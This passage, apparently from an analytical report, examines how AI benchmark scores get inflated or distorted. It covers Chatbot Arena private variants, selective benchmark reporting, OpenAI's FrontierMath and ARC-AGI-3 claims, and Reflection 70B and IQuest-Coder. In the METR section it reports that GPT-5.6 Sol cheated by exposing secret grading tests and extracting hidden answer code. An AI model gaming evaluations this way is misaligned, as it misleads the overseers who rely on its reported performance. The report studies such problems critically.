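The method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that conditions stay the same, and on Chatbot Arena they don't, because users' prompts change over time and the site retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models that differed in skill on two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks shifting halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the final ranking,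 because its old results still counted but it was never tested on the new mix. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement distorted Chatbot Arena's.

Even a perfectly estimated rating only measures how often these voters prefer a model's answers. A developer can raise it by making the answers more useful or more pleasing, and Zuckerberg's remark suggests that pleasing the voters was not hard.

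### Private testing before launch

The experimental Maverick seems to have been one of many versions Meta tried. Chatbot Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored and decide which to release. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random contests from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the period just before Llama 4's launch, and 10 to Google. Including the site's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

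These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The three months included the run-up to Meta's launch, so a different period might have put another company first. In the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Meta appears only as the "one provider" that tested 27. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so it isn't known whether Meta chose the highest-scoring version.

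Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer contests than commercial rivals did. Competing on the leaderboard gave them a motive to find unfairness, but it also let them enter their own models and observe the results.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that large developers received far more of Chatbot Arena's data. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

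Those prompts are valuable because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. With no data from the site, the model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no site data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The training helped the model do well on this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

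The experiment is strong evidence that the data can help on ArenaHard. It is weaker evidence about the live leaderboard, because a language model judged the answers instead of human voters. It also doesn't show that Meta, Google or OpenAI trained on their data in this way.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good and every vote is honest. Suppose a developer enters *n* identical variants. Each variant's rating is its true level plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation *s*. Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one error is less than *x* standard deviations above zero. The chance that all *n* errors are below that point is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. The expected value of the largest error is

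*s* × ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For *n* = 27 the integral is 2.00, so the best of 27 identical variants will on average appear two standard deviations better than it is. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of an error that large, but the chance that at least one of 27 will have one is 46%.

The size of *s* depends on the number of votes. If a model faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings and there are no ties, *s* is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

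| Identical variants tested | Expected error of the best, in standard deviations | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Ten variants give about three-quarters of the advantage of 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who could choose would have published the 1069 score. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

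The second result is harder to interpret because voters may really have liked one version more than the other. When variants differ in this way, the top scorer's lead comes partly from luck and partly from being better liked. If the random error in the scores has a standard deviation of *s* and the true ratings have a standard deviation of *t*, luck accounts for *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²) of the winner's expected lead. With *s* and *t* both at 11 points, the best of 27 variants would lead the average one by about 31 points, and half of that lead would be due to luck.

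The identical copies of Aya Vision ranked four places apart, so an error of 13 to 22 points might move a model by several places, but luck alone probably can't explain Llama 4's fall from second place to 32nd. The main cause was more likely that Meta had tuned one version for the leaderboard and then released a different one, as Zuckerberg described.

### The leaderboard's reply

The organization that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, disputed much of the study. In its best objection, Arena says the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulations arbitrarily, so the size of the simulated gain reflects their assumption rather than anything measured on the site. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing ten variants raises the expected best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, because by the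 formula above the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. This is a much more believable estimate of the gain from luck alone than 100 points. Arena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes come in, which is true of the gain from luck. If 3,000 votes produced an error of 13 points and the model then collects another 3,000, the error in its combined rating falls to about 6.

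However, new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters' tastes. Arena sees it as a benefit that private testing helps developers find their best models. That is fair if the developer releases the model it found and if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. Meta's experimental version didn't meet the first condition, and perhaps not the second. Arena also says in its reply that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it listed that version in second place.

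Arena is right that the margins of error for the identical copies of Aya Vision overlap and that their two scores are consistent with equal ability. But a developer who picks the higher of two such scores still benefits, because readers look at the rank and ignore the margin.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer can enter as many variants as there is room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that developers may test several variants, which suggests the existing version didn't. Willison, who had known about the previews, was surprised by how many there were.

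If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model gathered 2,000 new votes. This would have covered Meta's 27 variants. But a developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label, and some of the winning variant's luck remains in its score after the label is removed. If that variant had 2,000 votes before release, half the error would still be in its combined rating at that point. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score, which would let readers correct for the luck themselves.

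### Which benchmarks developers publish

A developer can select benchmarks in the same way, and in this case nobody outside the company can count how many it tried. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

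If only one developer reports a benchmark, readers can compare its model with rivals' models only if that developer tested those too, and the comparison depends on how carefully it tested them. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less to take standard measurements than to tell a story about their progress.

The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need specialized tests. Developers had little time to adopt benchmarks released late in 2025. The study also left out technical documents such as model cards, where developers may report results they omitted from their announcements. Measuring selective reporting requires knowing which tests each developer ran but didn't publish. CAISI came closer to this by testing DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported.

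Companies also increasingly write the tests. Across all benchmarks in the study, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, 64.5% of authors worked in industry. These figures count authors at any company, so they don't measure how often a developer reports results on its own benchmark.

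When a company tests its model on its own benchmark, it has chosen the tasks, may have seen them while building the model, and can look at the scores before deciding whether to publish the benchmark. Such a benchmark can still become useful if others adopt it, as OpenAI's competitors did with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024. A company-made benchmark is most suspect when only its maker reports results on it.

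### When a low score is the favorable one

Developers also test whether their models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. A low score on these tests is convenient for the company, because a high one may require it to add safeguards or delay a release. A company can get a low score without being dishonest, by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier obtained 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. However, the gap between them was ten times the improvement Anthropic reported for its next model, which scored 0.24. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about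 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better setup, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

A company's scores can be accurate without supporting its conclusion. OpenAI judged that its o3 model was close to its "high" threshold for biological risk but had not crossed it. On three of the four biological tests OpenAI reported, the model matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. It may have had good reasons, but readers can't infer them from the scores, even if an outside group reproduces every number, so they have to trust the company's judgement about risk.

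### A search for favored benchmarks

The best evidence against widespread gaming comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the formula

score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

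If developers train their models for the benchmarks they report, or choose to report those on which their models score well, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers, including Meta, had ever publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten that none of the eight had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder.

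To put the two sets on the same scale, Ho and colleagues included one shared benchmark at a time in both. They then estimated every model's capability from each set and averaged the differences. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. They describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their main estimate of 0.55 units a year, it would be slightly more than a fifth.

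To see whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each reference point and measured the gap again. These splits often produced gaps about as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

This counts against the idea that scores on developers' favorite benchmarks are badly inflated across the industry, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. The estimate is positive, and with only 19 benchmarks it is imprecise. Judging roughly from the average p-value, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of 0.3 units, or more than half a year's progress.

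The design also detects some kinds of gaming better than others. A benchmark counted as reported if any of the eight developers had used it. If Google and Anthropic each published only the tests that suited their own models, their different selections would be in the same set, and much of the advantage could cancel out. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and a lucky run or a specially tuned harness in a developer's announcement would not affect those scores.

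Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the result, funded the research and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with different choices. Detecting a case like Llama 4 would require different data, because the benchmarks did not include Chatbot Arena.

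## OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI has twice announced a high score on a benchmark run by an outside organization, and a much lower score then appeared under the same model's name. In December 2024 it reported about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the o3 it released four months later scored about 10%. In September 2026 it reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, but the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. As with Llama 4, much of the difference comes from what the testers ran, but in OpenAI's case some of the outside testers' scores were misleadingly low.

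### o3's 25% and 10%

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. A model answers by submitting a short program, and software checks the result. The benchmark appeared in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI presented o3 and reported a score of 25.2%, which The Decoder called a massive jump.

Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results for the released version of o3 on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). Crouse wrote that o3 had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's. Anyone who relied on that figure would have predicted the released model's score well, but the higher one was the headline.

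Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test. Its documentation for the benchmark's first version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation, or tested it on a different set of problems. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested the released o3 on 290.

The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. The released o3's score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if the larger set included all 180 of the earlier problems and all 29 correct answers were to those, the model would have scored 29 out of 180 on the earlier set, or 16%, well below 25%. Unless luck played an unusually large part, the model or the way OpenAI ran it must also have been different.

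ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computation as the preview had used. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had tested both models on an older set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. This drop may exaggerate the models' difference in mathematics, because OpenAI said the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released model directly on those puzzles.

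The harness probably mattered too. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, OpenAI had reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, with a programming tool, while Epoch AI's test gave 11%. That gap is larger than o3's, so the switch from preview to product is unlikely to be the only cause of such differences.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of o3's 15-point shortfall came from each cause, but these causes are enough to explain it without fabrication. OpenAI probably did have a system in December that scored 25%, but it never sold that system, so the score was a poor guide to the product. Readers couldn't have known in December that the released o3 would be a different model, and OpenAI may not have known either.

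When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize could have ignored the missing tasks and published 82%, or counted them as failures and published about 30%. It left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

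OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only on the day it announced o3. Some weeks later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing.

The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch AI asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, yet many of the mathematicians didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open.

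So OpenAI had a reason to want a high score and access to the answers, but that doesn't show that it trained o3 on them. The 10% score that Epoch AI measured is weak evidence that it didn't, since a model that had memorized many of the answers would probably have scored higher, even in a version that was cheaper to run.

Epoch AI has since used the withheld solutions to check later models. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the three easier tiers of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, an extra set of the hardest problems, it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, solving 55% of them and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the unseen Tier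 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the rest.

These results are evidence against a large benefit from OpenAI's access, but they don't rule out a moderate one. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had solutions to 237 problems and lacked them for 53, so the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. The results also come from later models, so they don't directly test the December 2024 score.

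### Epoch AI's corrections and the scores today

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath on June 12, 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A mistake in a question or its answer key usually counts against a model that reasons correctly, so the first version probably understated what models could do. In one public problem, for example, several models had found the right answer to the question as written, but the question was wrong. Both of o3's scores came from the first version, so these errors don't explain the gap between them.

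Epoch AI also had to choose how long models could work and what to do when a connection failed. In November 2025 it raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly running out. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, network errors and timeouts interrupted eight of the 48 problems, and the grader generally marked these as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%, which is one problem. If it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely, but the published margin of error of 2 points doesn't account for even the chance that it would have solved one or two of them. Epoch AI disclosed all this, and also that xAI had paid for the test.

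FrontierMath scores are now far above both of o3's scores. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. On the easier tiers, which o3 attempted, other leading models in OpenAI's table score about 86% to 90%. These scores leave little room for the benchmark to distinguish the best models. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that were still open in August. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, so a sponsor can't hold an answer key in advance.

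### OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so a model loses points if it forgets what it has learned and has to experiment again.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released before Astra, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI found this odd because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved an open problem in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026), Bigio and Sanders argued that the harness caused the low score.

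Before each move, the model wrote private reasoning, then chose a move and could add a short note. The official harness kept the moves and notes but discarded the reasoning. If the model had worked out that a lever moved two blocks at once but left this out of its note, it had to work it out again on the next turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

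OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" gives the model its earlier private reasoning at each step, and "compaction" summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and ran the test itself, but it gave a specific cause that others could check, since the games and both settings are available to outsiders. The size of the gain on the private games, which determine the official score, is less certain. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the private games because the public ones are harder, but in the official harness Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones.

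ARC Prize used a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the people who build tools around it. The Decoder reported a test with Duke University in which a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a familiar game, but the model scored zero on an unfamiliar one. A harness like that contains knowledge about the game, so a score achieved with it is a poor measure of the model's ability to learn.

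OpenAI's two settings contain no such knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings acceptable if every customer could use them. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this tolerable if testers reported the settings and costs. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and that reading seems right.

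Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2%, while Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's own run with a different harness and different games. According to The Decoder's headline, OpenAI claimed that Sol was better than Opus 5, but the two scores don't show that.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

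| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

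With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort level, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same rules. On cases Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took just over a quarter of the time.

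ARC Prize now reports both scores. The adapter's score is more useful for learning what Astra can do in the form available to OpenAI's customers. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies through the same interface, and for judging whether a model can select what to write down on its own.

TNW's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The same two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games, so they can't have produced 99.9% without a much better model. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim it showed artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people do.

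TNW is right, however, to criticize a table in OpenAI's launch post that lists Astra at 99.9% next to Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness for Astra, but it doesn't say that the other two models' scores came from the standard one. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without this caveat.

The difference between 7.8% and 99.9% comes from changing both the model and the harness. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 7.8% and 62.7%, so the new model accounts for 55 points. Changing Astra's harness adds another 37. Changing the harness first would give different shares, since that change added only 25 points for Sol on the public games. Either way, Astra is a very large improvement, and OpenAI could have shown that with a fair comparison.

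OpenAI almost certainly knew about the problem, because five weeks earlier it had argued publicly that 7.8% understated Sol. A forum commenter, intenex, quoted a line from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the harness used for Astra. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI told careful readers about the difference but still used the lower number in the comparison.

ARC Prize's own figures have limitations too. Each score comes from a single run instead of an average, so luck may partly explain why Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning in the standard harness. ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, it would presumably have had to stop the runs early and might have published lower scores.

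### The figures that changed after launch

OpenAI also edited other scores in the launch post after publishing it. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, then withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon.

| Score | First version (%) | About 5:20 p.m. on September 3 (%) | Evening of September 4 (%) |
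|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Most of these edits made Astra look better, either by improving its own score or by lowering another model's. But the last one reduced Astra's lead over Sol by doubling Sol's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. TNW found that two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark also went up. By the next evening, OpenAI had reversed several of the changes, including the improvement in Astra's hallucination rate.

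OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate of what users could get.

This explanation is plausible for some of the changes. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's fall of almost 10 points amounts to four problems. According to a footnote in a version of the post that again gives 5.5%, ExploitBench allows a model 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a level of reasoning it didn't sell for Sol, so both figures can be accurate.

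OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published version. Both are ARC Prize's adapter scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI says in its post that it reports the best score at any effort level, so it probably replaced one row of ARC Prize's table with another. Picking the best of six runs favors the developer, but here it added only 1.3 points.

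The hallucination rate is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote and ran that test itself. Anka Reuel, who led the *Evaluation Cards* study, and Mike Hardy, also at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of questions. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is within normal variation. Reuel and Hardy described the edits as a search for better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure.

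Chen's account explains the reversals and the edits that hurt Astra better than a plan to deceive does. But readers learned of the changes from archived copies, and OpenAI gave Fortune conflicting reasons for withdrawing the post. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. A company that wants readers to accept unexplained numbers loses some credibility when it does this, even if every edit was innocent.

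### Three estimates for one model

An outside evaluator can also reach very different results from the same runs. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

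| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underestimate Sol, which might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids both problems but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed all three figures.

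METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Its judgement is therefore less independent of OpenAI than "external evaluation" suggests.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can't see what a less favorable report would have looked like after the same review, so they have to rely on METR's reputation for candor. METR published all three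 estimates and the terms of its agreement, which is a good reason to rely on that reputation.

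## Three little-known companies: Reflection 70B, IQuest-Coder and DeepSeek R1

Most readers didn't know HyperWrite, IQuestLab or DeepSeek when the companies said their new models could compete with those of the large American laboratories. Outside testers couldn't reproduce HyperWrite's scores for Reflection 70B. IQuestLab cut its main score for IQuest-Coder by 5 points after a developer found a flaw in the test. DeepSeek's scores for R1 held up. All three companies let people download their models, which helped outsiders find the problems with Reflection 70B and IQuest-Coder within days. But outsiders can't check every claim by downloading a model. For example, they can learn little that way about what DeepSeek spent on training.

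### Reflection 70B and its corrected scores

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the writing-software startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model." He had built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* reports that the extra training data came from another startup, Glaive. According to Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer also said that the model beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested and far outperformed Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

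Outside testers soon reported that they could not reproduce the scores, and Shumer apologized five days after the launch. He later conceded that the model had not achieved the results he first reported, according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). About a month after the launch, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the original and corrected scores.

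| Benchmark | Original score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

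Chaudhary blamed a bug in the test code that mishandled responses from an outside service and raised the scores on MATH and GSM8K. Those two scores fell the most, which fits his explanation. The HumanEval score fell by about three of 164 problems, which could be chance. But Chaudhary also said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model at launch, replied that at least four had changed.

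The corrected scores are only 2.7 points lower on average, so if they are right, outside testers should have come close to Shumer's original figures. Perhaps the testers didn't because they were running faulty files, since Chaudhary admitted that he and Shumer hadn't checked whether people could easily download and run the model. Or the corrected scores may also be too high. They came from the company that had supplied the training data, and Shumer had invested in that company. Chaudhary published the model, the data and the test code, so a skeptic could repeat his October test, but that would not show what had produced the September scores.

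Some early users also suspected that the Reflection 70B service hosted by Glaive was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user named gileneo made this accusation in *Report*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One participant objected that anyone could run the posted model and blamed a faulty connection at OpenRouter. Another replied that OpenRouter had only forwarded requests to the private service, whose answers and way of dividing text into tokens pointed to Claude.

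Chaudhary confirmed that some of the odd behavior was reproducible but denied using Claude. Some of it may be innocent, because a model trained on text from other chatbots can pick up their habits and even their names. A Reddit user found that the released training data often contained the phrase "as an AI language model," which suggests that a chatbot wrote some of it. Training on such text can't easily explain the token evidence, though. Further training normally doesn't change how a model divides text into tokens, so a version of Llama should still divide it as Llama does. If the users measured the tokens correctly, their result is the best evidence that another model was answering.

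The October release couldn't settle the question either. Another Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary could have used the intervening month to train a new model to imitate the behavior people had reported. Unlike people who download a model, users of a hosted service can't be sure that the same files answer every prompt, so they have to trust whoever runs it.

Shumer's method held up better than his reported scores. He had trained the model to check its own reasoning before answering. Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4* judged that OpenAI's o1, released a week after Reflection 70B, had largely validated this technique. A reader who found the method plausible in September 2024 was therefore right, but its plausibility was weak evidence for the scores.

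### IQuest-Coder's look into the future

IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released IQuest-Coder on January 1, 2026. It reported that the version with 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) solved 81.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. By January 4 it had corrected this to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026). The correction lowered the number of problems solved from 407 to 381.

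Each problem is a real bug from a public software project, whose past changes are recorded by a program called Git. The model should see the project only as it was before anyone fixed the bug. IQuestLab had used an outdated test environment in which the record also included later changes, so the model could look up the official fix and copy it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* credits a developer called Xeophon with discovering this.

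IQuestLab ran the test again in the official environment. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the corrected result with other companies' models. The table below also includes the first score.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder, first score | 81.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 59.3 |
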